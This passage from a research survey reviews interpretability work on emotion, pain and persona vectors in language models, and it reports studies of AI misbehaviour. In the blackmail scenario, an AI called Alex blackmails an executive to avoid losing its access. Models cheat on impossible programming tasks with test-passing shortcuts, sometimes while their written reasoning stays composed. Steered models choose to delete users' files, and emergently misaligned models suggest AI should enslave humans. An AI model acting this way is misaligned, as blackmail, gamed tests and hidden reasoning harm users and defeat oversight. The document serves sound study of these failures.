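In one transcript from a variant of the scenario, the "desperate" vector first became strongly active when the model read about Kyle's desperation, in his plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. The vector was active again when Alex reasoned that it had only seven minutes before losing access and decided to use what it knew. Activity dropped when Alex went back to routine email.

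The researchers also compared six versions of the prompt, running each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activity and lower "calm" activity before the model had written anything. Because the wording of the prompts also differed, this comparison can't show that the vectors caused the blackmail, so the researchers tested this by steering. The table gives the results for one version of the blackmail scenario and for one programming task, described below. The steering strength was 0.05, a tenth of that in the preference experiment.

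| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Other emotions had different effects, so steering probably didn't just damage the model's judgement. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so negative emotions don't all increase it. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then declined. At high strengths, Alex angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with. Suppressing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed fewer moral doubts. These are recognisable effects of the emotions, and describing the vectors only as positive or negative wouldn't have predicted them.

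When the researchers steered strongly away from "calm", Alex often revealed the affair to the entire company, which didn't count as blackmail. A lower blackmail rate at that strength therefore doesn't mean better behaviour.

How much the "desperate" vector contributes without steering is less clear. The fall from 22% to zero suggests that its normal activity matters. But subtracting a fixed amount, unlike ablation, can push the activation past neutral and towards an opposite state such as calm. A vector averaged over 1,200 stories could also combine features for discussing desperation with features for acting on it, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 only a feature of the second kind led to blackmail.

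### Cheating without visible desperation

In the programming task in the table, the model has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. For a list of 100,000 numbers, Python's built-in function takes about five times longer than the limit. An honest model would report that the requirement can't be met. But the lists in the tests all increase in regular steps, and a simple formula gives the sum of any such list. The model can therefore pass the tests by writing a function that checks whether the first few numbers follow the pattern and then applies the formula. In one steered run, the function checked only the first ten numbers, so it would give a wrong answer without warning for a list that broke the pattern at the eleventh.

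In one run without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active after the model cheated with a shortcut that worked. Across seven impossible tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Steering with "calm" had the opposite effect, with the model cheating about 65% of the time when steered strongly away from it and about 10% when steered strongly towards it.

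Suppressing "calm" and amplifying "desperate" both increased cheating, but they affected the model's written reasoning differently. With "calm" suppressed, the text contained interruptions in capital letters, questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. With "desperate" amplified, the model could cheat just as often while its reasoning remained composed and methodical, so someone reading the transcript would have no reason to think that a representation of desperation was involved.

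Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor vectors such as "desperate" and examine the model's output more closely when they spike. It also warns against training models not to express negative emotions, because the representations might remain and the model might learn to conceal them. Hollowell's results suggest that a monitor triggered by isolated peaks could often be reacting to punctuation or numbers, so averages over longer passages would probably be more reliable.

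Research on other models gives the steering results some support. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion vectors changed behaviour in models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering also had odd side effects, such as Chinese tokens from Qwen and emoji from Gemma. These findings support the claim that emotion vectors have a general influence on what models write, which is weaker than the claim that desperation leads models to blackmail or cheat. Hollowell and van der Ben and colleagues studied the representations without steering.

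### Warmth, sycophancy and post-training

The same vectors affect how the model treats people. In one test of sycophancy, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and proposed painting something specific with a date on it. When steered toward "loving", it encouraged the belief and suggested painting hopeful scenes. Steering away from "loving" made it blunter than usual, and steering away from "calm" made it swear at the user and demand that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

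In the sycophancy tests, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. More "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but also made the model more likely to go along with a user's mistake, so no single emotional setting improves everything. The researchers hope that training can separate warmth from agreement, so that a model can disagree kindly.

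Post-training changed how active the emotion vectors were in Sonnet 4.5 just before the Assistant's reply. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, and vectors such as "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. The changes were very similar for neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have altered the Assistant's general tone.

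The replies changed in the same direction. When a user asked how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, the model before post-training wrote that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. After post-training, it wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence" if it had anything like continuous experience. When a user praised it lavishly, the model gave a flattered reply before post-training, but afterwards wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that training against both flattery and hostility may have made the Assistant's manner quieter and more sombre.

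The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after post-training. Hollowell's replication makes this more plausible because it found a similar arrangement of emotions in a model without post-training, although that model comes from another company. A direct test would be to extract the vectors separately from both versions of one model.

The vectors are also active in ordinary work. When a user asked about a contract they had forgotten to attach, activation of the "surprised" vector rose sharply as the model detected that the file was missing. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model registered how much of its token budget it had used. These examples show that the vectors can activate in fitting ways when no one has written an emotional scene, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose them from the top-ranked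 examples among more than 6,000 transcripts.

### Are these emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026), Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists who study emotion, challenged the term "functional emotions". They argue that an emotion has to both help interpret a situation in its context and reorganise how the mind works in response. They don't object that Claude lacks a body or conscious feeling.

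Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the idea that Claude's emotion representations play a role in interpretation. In people, an emotion depends on a judgement about what an event means, such as whether it matters and whether one can control it, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's representations track emotional significance in a similar way. But they are suspicious of the consistent vector for each emotion. A review of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no region that was consistently and specifically active for one emotion, and later work suggests that the pattern for an emotion varies between people and occasions. They therefore think a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear is than a state of fear.

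The argument from variability is not very strong. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it would be a single direction however much the individual cases differed, and the method can't show that fear looks the same inside the model every time. Goldenberg and Gross also accept that an emotion could exist in something other than a brain, so it is unclear why it would need to vary as brain activity does. The Tylenol test is also a simple case of interpretation in context, since the words and the user's mood stay the same while the danger changes.

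Their claim that the method finds concepts is better supported. Sofroniew and colleagues agree, and recommend reading the results as evidence that models represent emotion concepts that influence behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much the word "functional" implies.

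The more substantial objection concerns whether Claude's emotion representations reorganise its processing, as emotions do in people. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions about threats, affects what they remember and prepares them to act, and these changes last for a while before fading. Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence for this in Claude mixed, although nearly everything they say about it is negative. In their view, Claude's emotion representations influence the output in the same way as any other part of the context, and the network runs through the same fixed structure each time, with no narrowing of attention, no faster decisions and no sustained change in motivation.

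A standard transformer runs the same layers for every token, so an emotion can't speed up a single pass. But it could in principle narrow attention. A fear vector might direct attention towards threats, much as the "opposite" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced where some heads attended. Goldenberg and Gross report no measurements that rule this out. Sofroniew and colleagues raise the possibility that some heads pick out a preferred activity by its valence.

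A model can also spend more or less time on a decision by writing more or less reasoning. The steered transcripts contain changes of roughly this kind, such as frantic searching for a way out or a loss of moral hesitation. These changes go beyond tone, so the claim that motivation doesn't shift seems too strong.

The evidence on persistence favours Goldenberg and Gross. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model throughout the blackmail test, so they supplied the persistence themselves, and they looked for a lasting state but didn't find one. They reply that persistence may be the wrong requirement for a transformer, because it can attend to earlier text and activate the same emotion again whenever it is relevant, whereas a brain has to keep the state going. If that produced the same pattern of behaviour over time, the difference in mechanism might not matter much for a functional definition.

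Researchers could test whether it does produce that pattern. They could activate an emotion vector briefly, through one alarming message or a few tokens of steering, and then change the subject. Later in the conversation, they could measure whether the model attends more to threats, changes how long it reasons, and makes different choices on unrelated tasks. If several of these changed together and gradually returned to normal, Claude would meet most of Goldenberg and Gross's standard. If the effects stopped when the alarming passage ended, "emotion concept" would be the more accurate term.

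## A direction for pain and what it does

Pain matters more than most emotions in arguments about how people should treat AI systems, and the method behind emotion vectors can also produce a vector for pain. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for one in 25 open models. It defines pain as a state that its subject typically dislikes and tries to end, and that disrupts normal reasoning or behaviour. This definition covers grief and humiliation as well as the pain of a cut finger, and it doesn't presuppose conscious experience.

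The first version of the study, dated 12 September 2026, concluded that models would harm users to get relief from pain. The researchers then ran many more tests, and the 31 October version no longer supports that conclusion. It still reports that the direction exists and that steering with it makes some models choose harmful actions.

### Separating pain from its neighbours

The main dataset has 200 sentences. Half describe pain, in five categories: physical pain, psychological pain such as grief, social pain such as exclusion, moral injury (being forced to act against one's values), and cognitive pain such as repeated failure. The other half are controls, most of which share one property with pain:

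- fear, where something threatens the speaker but hasn't hurt them
- negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust
- bad states of the world, such as degradation or taxes
- bodily sensations that don't hurt, such as sunlight on the skin
- neutral statements, such as "The train enters the station."

Each sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences. From the result, they removed the directions that accounted for half the variation among the controls, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had done with their emotion vectors.

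The models ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. On held-out natural-language sentences, the direction ranked a pain sentence above a control 91–100% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy was similar for small and large models. It was also similar with and without post-training, so the direction probably comes from pretraining.

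The words alone can produce much of this separation. When Tagliabue and colleagues built the same direction from fixed word embeddings, it still ranked pain above the controls 84–88% of the time. A harder test used sentences that describe an injury but state that it doesn't hurt. In every model, these scored below the pain sentences and above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury but mostly to pain.

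The overlap between the pain and fear directions depends on what the researchers subtract. They measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. With a neutral baseline, the similarity is 0.58. When fear was one of the controls for pain, the subtraction removed part of what the two share, and the average similarity was only 0.12.

The measured similarity between pain and fear depends on the baseline, as an invented example with two dimensions shows. Suppose the activations average (0, 0) for neutral sentences, (4, 0) for fear sentences and (3, 4) for pain sentences. With neutral sentences as the baseline, the pain direction is (3, 4) and its cosine similarity to the fear direction, (4, 0), is 0.6. If the baseline for pain is instead the average of the neutral and fear sentences, (2, 0), the pain direction becomes (1, 4) and the similarity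 falls to 0.24, even though the activations are the same.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lower one shows that the direction used in the later experiments overlaps little with fear, which is useful when steering. It doesn't show that models represent pain and fear as nearly unrelated states. Sadness, which wasn't among the five controls, overlapped more with the pain direction (0.38) than fear did.

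Sparse autoencoders were less helpful. In three models, the researchers picked out 110 features that were more active on pain sentences than on controls, but none tracked pain reliably. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active in any of the comparisons.

### Whose pain is it?

To be a candidate for the model's own pain, the direction should respond more to harm aimed at the model than to someone else's suffering. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 420 short conversations to test this. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or told it that it wasn't a person. In others, the user was grieving, abused or physically hurt. The rest were ordinary requests and chat.

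The researchers measured each conversation just before the model's reply and expressed the result in standard deviations from the average conversation. Harm aimed at the model scored +0.43, ordinary conversations −0.35, and the user's suffering −0.60. Harm to the model scored above the user's suffering in all 25 models. On the fear and negative-emotion directions, the user's suffering scored higher than harm to the model.

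Gaslighting scored highest on the pain direction, at +0.85. A user's migraine or broken arm scored −1.43, lower than factual questions. Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 for fear but only +0.23 for pain, which fits the distinction between fear of a threat and pain from a present harm.

The two sets of conversations differ in more than their target, however. The harms to the model are mostly hostility and pressure, while the user suffers from things like bereavement and kidney stones. Three further tests address this:

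1. The researchers repeated the measurement with fixed word embeddings. The gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models. With four sets of embeddings, it ranged from −0.44 to 0.30, so the words alone don't produce the effect.
2. They wrote 60 messages that praised, comforted or validated the model, in case the direction responds to any remark about "you". These averaged −0.03, lower than the hostile messages in 24 of the 25 models. They still scored above ordinary conversations, so being the subject of the remark may account for part of the effect.
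3. They turned insults around, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Among the 41 pairs in which only the target changed, the score fell by an average of 0.39.

The third test is the most informative because it keeps the content nearly constant. The target clearly matters, but the drop is less than half the original gap. The rest of the gap probably reflects the difference between insults and grief.

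Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, also held the content constant and got a more mixed result. He presented each of 20 insults and threats as aimed at the assistant, at a coworker, or at the user by their partner. In the largest of three models, Qwen 2.5 32B, harm to the assistant scored highest in 15 of 64 layers, most of them early. It did so in 6 of 28 layers in a smaller Qwen model and 3 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the late layers of all three models, harm to the other people scored higher.

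The direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own, even where harm to the model scores highest. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't separate these possibilities, because it always measured activations when the model was about to reply. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to answer, harm to the user scored +0.46. The model's assigned identity hardly affected the harm score, which stayed between +0.57 and +0.60 whether the model was playing Marie Curie, a talking teapot or a masochist.

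In another version, the insults were dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing. By the researchers' measure, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about a fifth of its normal size, but the fictional setting also weakened the other directions. Together, these tests are consistent with a direction that represents the pain of the next speaker, like the vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found for the emotions of whoever is speaking. The evidence is inconclusive because the researchers couldn't tell how fully a model had taken on an identity it was given in one line. On the earlier tests for a psychological reading, the pain direction does fairly well on specificity, but the evidence doesn't establish ownership.

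### From unease to worthlessness

Tagliabue and colleagues next gave models neutral sentences, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, each followed by "I feel:", and added the direction while the models continued the text. At the usual strength, the added vector was about 0.6 times as long as the typical residual stream activation, slightly stronger than in the preference experiment on emotions.

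As the steering strength increased, the output of all 25 models changed in a similar way. It was first about feeling trapped or lost, then about being worthless, unloved or a failure, and finally became repetitive or nonsensical. It contained almost no bodily language. A second version of the direction was built from sentences with a rigid template. Decoding this version directly into vocabulary showed that it promoted words such as "burning", but steering with it had much the same result in 23 models.

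The researchers suggest that models without bodies may have little use for representing physical pain, or that it plays a smaller part in their training data. Alternatively, the direction may be misnamed. Four of its five categories aren't physical, and they may share something closer to worthlessness than to pain. Ferrara found no words for physical pain in any of 160 steered completions from Llama 3.1 8B. At the usual steering strength, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless", but five of those nine were lists of options that the model had made up, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

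### The two-button experiment

Researchers who study animal pain sometimes measure how much an animal will give up for a painkiller. Tagliabue and colleagues adapted this by offering models two buttons. They described one as relieving the model's pain, often while leaving someone else worse off. They usually described the other as flipping a switch connected to nothing. The model chose by replying with the name of a button, such as "violet" or "yellow", and the only feedback was the word "Done."

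The experiment used versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The released models tended to say that an AI doesn't feel pain, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on 1,684 examples designed to remove such denials. None of the examples mentioned buttons or pain. The 32B model denied having feelings in all eight of its answers to questions about its state before this training, and in none afterwards. The exact rates therefore don't apply to the released models, but comparisons between steered and unsteered runs remain valid.

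The table shows how often the 32B model first chose the relief button when the alternative was the switch that did nothing.

| What the relief button also does | Pain direction | Random direction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7% | 80.7% | 86.4% |
| Makes the model's next answer worse | 25.0% | 18.8% | 0.7% |
| Deletes the user's files | 30.2% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Gives the user a painful zap | 52.2% | 33.9% | 1.5% |
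| Deletes another language model | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.5% |
| Deletes the user's poems and photos of their children | 54.7% | 15.3% | 0.0% |

The first version of the study interpreted the harmful choices as harm the models accepted in exchange for relief. Its strongest evidence came from what the models did after the first press. In some runs, the button switched off the steering. In others, it did nothing, and the model wasn't told. With the button that deleted photos, the 32B model pressed again in 23.8% of trials after real relief and 93.6% after fake relief.

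A simpler explanation is that pain steering makes the model choose harmful buttons, and the model goes back to avoiding harm once a working button ends the steering. This would produce the same gap even if the model were not seeking relief. The first row of the table also counts against relief-seeking. When relief had no drawback, a relief-seeking model should have chosen it at least as often under pain steering as without steering, but the pain direction made the 32B model choose it less often.

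### Harm without relief

The later tests support the simpler explanation. The October version reports that models made harmful choices in 75% of trials when steered with the pain direction, 13% with a random direction and none without steering. But models also chose harmful buttons with no promised relief. When choosing between deleting the user's photos and turning on a lamp, the model deleted the photos in 83% of trials under the pain direction and 10% under a sadness direction.

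Ferrara repeated this comparison with Qwen 2.5 32B. Without fine-tuning, the model deleted the photos in 80% of trials under the pain direction and 29% under sadness. With fine-tuning, the rates were 83% and 16%. The harmful choices therefore don't require fine-tuning, and they don't follow from just any unpleasant emotion. But the difference between pain and sadness depends on what the other button does. Tagliabue and colleagues report that sadness also led the model to choose harm when that button did nothing or deleted a spam folder.

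The original experiment used only ten random directions, and averaging their results can hide one that happens to disrupt the model badly. After Dillon Plunkett shared his own analysis of random directions, the researchers tested another 100. They still conclude that pain steering disrupts harm avoidance, but they no longer conclude that the model is seeking relief.

Other researchers reached a similar view within weeks of the first version. Allchin and colleagues replicated and extended the two-button experiment in September 2026 and summed up their conclusion in the title *Steering, not relief-seeking*.

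One follow-up test asked the steered model which button was better and which was worse. The model named the same button for both on 52% of prompts, close to the 50% expected from random answers. Its choices are therefore weak evidence of what it prefers, and it is hard to read deleting the photos as a decision that relief, or anything else, was worth losing them.

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether models would seek relief without being told what a button or tool did. In one design, each button press slightly weakened the steering. The model pressed the button on 4.2 of 10 turns under the pain direction, 4.7 under a random direction and 5.0 with no steering. In another, OLMo-2 32B had a reset tool with no description that removed the steering. It used the tool on 2–5% of turns under the pain direction and 7–9% under a random one. Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B never used it in about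 1,400 turns each, even when they described their state as crushing or oppressive.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. A press stopped the steering only for new tokens, while earlier tokens stayed steered, so the model may not have been able to detect much relief. Training to deny feelings might also have kept the released models from acting on their states. In earlier runs of the same reset test, however, models removed a general negative-valence direction on 21–35% of turns. Those runs aren't directly comparable, but they suggest the test can detect something like relief-seeking.

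Animals exposed to pain they can't escape sometimes stop trying to get away, even once an exit is available. The researchers also suggest that pain steering might produce a similar state, which would fit with the model's talk of worthlessness and failure. But the first version treated relief-seeking as evidence of a pain-like state, and this interpretation treats its absence as consistent with one too. To be convincing, the idea needs a prediction that could fail, for example that steering reduces effort on unrelated tasks the model can still do, and that the effect depends on whether the model had earlier been able to stop the steering. The researchers call for dedicated tests and list a simpler possibility, that steering overloads the model's decision-making.

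The narrow range of strengths at which the effect appears is consistent with overload. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the usual strength, the model chose to delete the photos 40% of the time when that button was listed first and 71% when it was listed second, so the order of the options was affecting the choice at least as much as their consequences were.

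### What happens without steering

Insults activate the pain direction, so they might make a model more likely to cause harm. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this by having an unsteered model choose between buttons after an abusive conversation. It never made a harmful choice in 560 trials. Researchers can override a model's harm avoidance by adding the direction themselves, but the activation from abuse was not enough to do so in these trials.

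Removing the pain directions didn't reveal an everyday role for them either. When the researchers did this and gave the models 100 hostile conversations, the replies of 24 of the 25 models were essentially unchanged. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest post-trained model, which treated hostility as a joke in up to 26 of the conversations. For example, when told that it thought and felt nothing, it congratulated the user on their sense of humour. It never responded this way before the ablation or after the removal of a fear or random direction.

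Ablation had little to remove from the other models' replies, which mostly agreed with the user or explained that the models had no feelings. The direction could still have effects that don't appear in the text. So far, there is good evidence that models represent pain and that adding the representation changes their choices, but very little evidence that the representation influences what they do in normal use.

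### The "AI torture chamber"

Public discussion mostly followed the first version. On 28 September, McRae's *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (2026) presented relief-seeking as the finding. Salvaggio notes that a headline in *The Independent* saying AI "feels pain" remained online after the revision. The coverage was only partly a misreading, because the researchers had claimed to show relief-seeking, though never conscious pain. The original title ended with "Act to Relieve It", which a later version shortened to "Act on It".

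In late September, a GitHub user applied the pain steering to small open models in a project called "AI torture chamber". Critics asked GitHub to remove it. One critic urged people to report the project in large numbers and described the model's "testimony of pain" as "absolutely horrendous" (quoted in Koebler, 2026, *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*). Some critics sent death threats, according to Ferreira (2026, *'AI Torture Chamber' triggers massive backlash for putting chatbots in simulated pain*).

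Steering with the pain direction makes a model write about worthlessness after a sentence about receipts. The intervention would produce vivid descriptions like this whether or not the model felt anything, so we can't use them to decide whether it does.

Tagliabue and colleagues give a reason for welfare concern that doesn't depend on that output. They argue that if the state is similar enough to pain, and if models can experience it or unconscious pain can matter morally, experiments like theirs affect something important. Because they are uncertain about this, they say they try to use the lowest effective steering strength, avoid unnecessary repeat runs and make scenarios no more extreme than necessary. A project meant to produce distress for its own sake takes none of these precautions. Salvaggio reports that Berg condemned it as "gratuitously cruel" and corrupting.

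Some critics of the project deny that models can suffer. Hawking (2026), in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, argues that pain requires consciousness, which models lack, but that enjoying a simulation of torture still reflects badly on a person. Koebler also denies that models are conscious and sees the dispute as a sign of how far the discussion of model welfare has gone wrong. AI companies disagree too. Lake (2026), in *Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models*, reports that Anthropic has begun to make policies on model welfare, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, considers the implications of such policies potentially dangerous.

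Salvaggio argues more specifically against reading the experiment as evidence of felt pain. Besides his comparison with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, he argues that the direction may encode the first-person position of whoever is about to speak, since an insult attacks the speaker in a way that a user's broken arm doesn't. He also points out that the buttons were only labels, and that the model wrote the name of one.

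The last objection is the weakest, because a language model does everything by writing text, including deleting files when it has the tools. But the objection does limit how far the results apply to a model working with a real user's photos. As the bridge comparison implies, steering a model into talking as if it were in pain can't show that it is. The objection about the speaker matters most, because the tests of harm to the model and to the user were supposed to add what the bridge experiment lacked, a link between the representation and the model itself. Lake quotes Berg's view that the models seemed to respond strongly only to their own "pain", but the October version leaves open the possibility that they were responding to the next speaker's. To separate the two, the researchers suggest giving a model a new identity through fine-tuning, which should be harder to override than a line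 in a prompt.

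## Character traits and the Assistant persona

A character trait should show up in many situations, whereas an emotion may last for a sentence. A sycophantic assistant, for example, praises a weak essay and agrees with a user's mistaken diagnosis. Researchers have found directions for traits like sycophancy and used them to study how training can accidentally change a model's character. They usually treat a trait as belonging to a persona, a character the model can play, such as the Assistant.

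### From a description to a persona vector

Chen and colleagues developed a method in 2025 that needs only the name of a trait and a short description. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of their work, describes how it produces a direction:

1. An automatic procedure writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it.
2. The model answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
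3. At each layer, the researchers subtract the average activation for answers without the trait from the average for answers with it.

Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Subtraction always produces a vector, whether or not the model represents the trait, so they tested each vector by steering the model with it. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user, and the "hallucination" vector made it invent information. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) later applied the same method to 53 traits.

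To test whether the vectors could be used to monitor a model, the researchers wrote system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that ranged from discouraging a trait to strongly encouraging it. The matching vector became active before the model began its answer, and its strength predicted how much of the trait the answer would show. The researchers designed the prompts to produce large differences, so a gradual change in an ordinary conversation may be harder to detect.

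The vectors can also predict what a training dataset will do to a model's character. For this, the researchers compare the answers in the dataset with the answers the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = average score of the training answers − average score of the model's own answers

If the training answers score 5 for sycophancy and the model's own answers score 2, the difference of 3 suggests that training will make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answers already scored 5, the same data should have little effect on its sycophancy.

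This measure was good at predicting which of the researchers' datasets would produce which trait. It also worked on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the samples that scored highest for a trait increased it more than training on random samples did, and low-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

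Chen and colleagues tried two ways to keep bad data from changing a model's character. Subtracting the vector after training reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding the vector during training worked better. The added vector already shifts the model towards evil, so the weights don't have to learn that shift from the data. The shift disappears when the researchers stop adding the vector. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and reports little or no loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a preliminary check, the researchers added the "evil" vector while training on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before training and 68.8 after the same training without the vector.

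Researchers can also combine traits. *PERSONA* reports that trait vectors lie almost at right angles to each other, so adding two of them produces both traits. On a personality benchmark, this approach scored 9.60, while fine-tuning (further training on examples) scored 9.61. Although these vectors can control traits, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which followed four of them through training, treats them as a useful but incomplete summary of how the model produces a trait.

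### Emergent misalignment

When Chen and colleagues trained models on a dataset that contained wrong answers to maths questions, the models became more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the published study. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

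Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

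A model fine-tuned on bad answers might be copying the attitude of whoever wrote them. The OpenAI team therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned. Since a score contains so little information, the team suggests that training draws on something the model already represents. This may be a persona, because the model's written reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT before training, but afterwards sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" instead.

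### Features for bad characters

To look for such a persona in GPT-4o's activations, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from the model's pretraining data. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased.
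2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features.
3. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The feature that controlled misalignment best was tenth in the original ranking. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or similar content, such as scathing reviews.

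Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature's activity also increased more in every misaligned model in the study than in any aligned one. The suppression result suggests that the feature contributes to the misbehaviour even when nobody is amplifying it.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned during pretraining to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more active is an easy way to make bad car advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.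 The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The toxic persona doesn't explain everything, however. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire feature did reduce accuracy. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effects of any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety across eight open models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly equal overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how much they deceived, flattered or discriminated.

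The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although tests detected no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment with little training. After about 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good advice from another field may suppress the general bad character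 without removing the habit of writing insecure code.

### How robust is the persona explanation?

A misaligned model can appear to recover more quickly than it really does. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behaviour, and more risky advice didn't undo it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths were matched, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. They also found that sudden changes in the trained weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, didn't consistently accompany it.

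*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that this evidence about weights is correlational and lacks a baseline. It also identifies the relevant part of activation space before any misaligned training and compares its effects with those of random directions. This is a stronger design than reading features off an already misaligned model, since those features might only describe the result of the training. The point about answer length still stands and is worth checking in other studies of reversal.

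A rival explanation is that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep its personas apart, rather than shifting the Assistant towards a particular bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its other personas' questionnaire answers unchanged. If the Assistant still turned bad, a shift towards harmful characters could happen without a general collapse. Domingues and colleagues regard the cause of emergent misalignment as unresolved, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data.

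### The Assistant Axis

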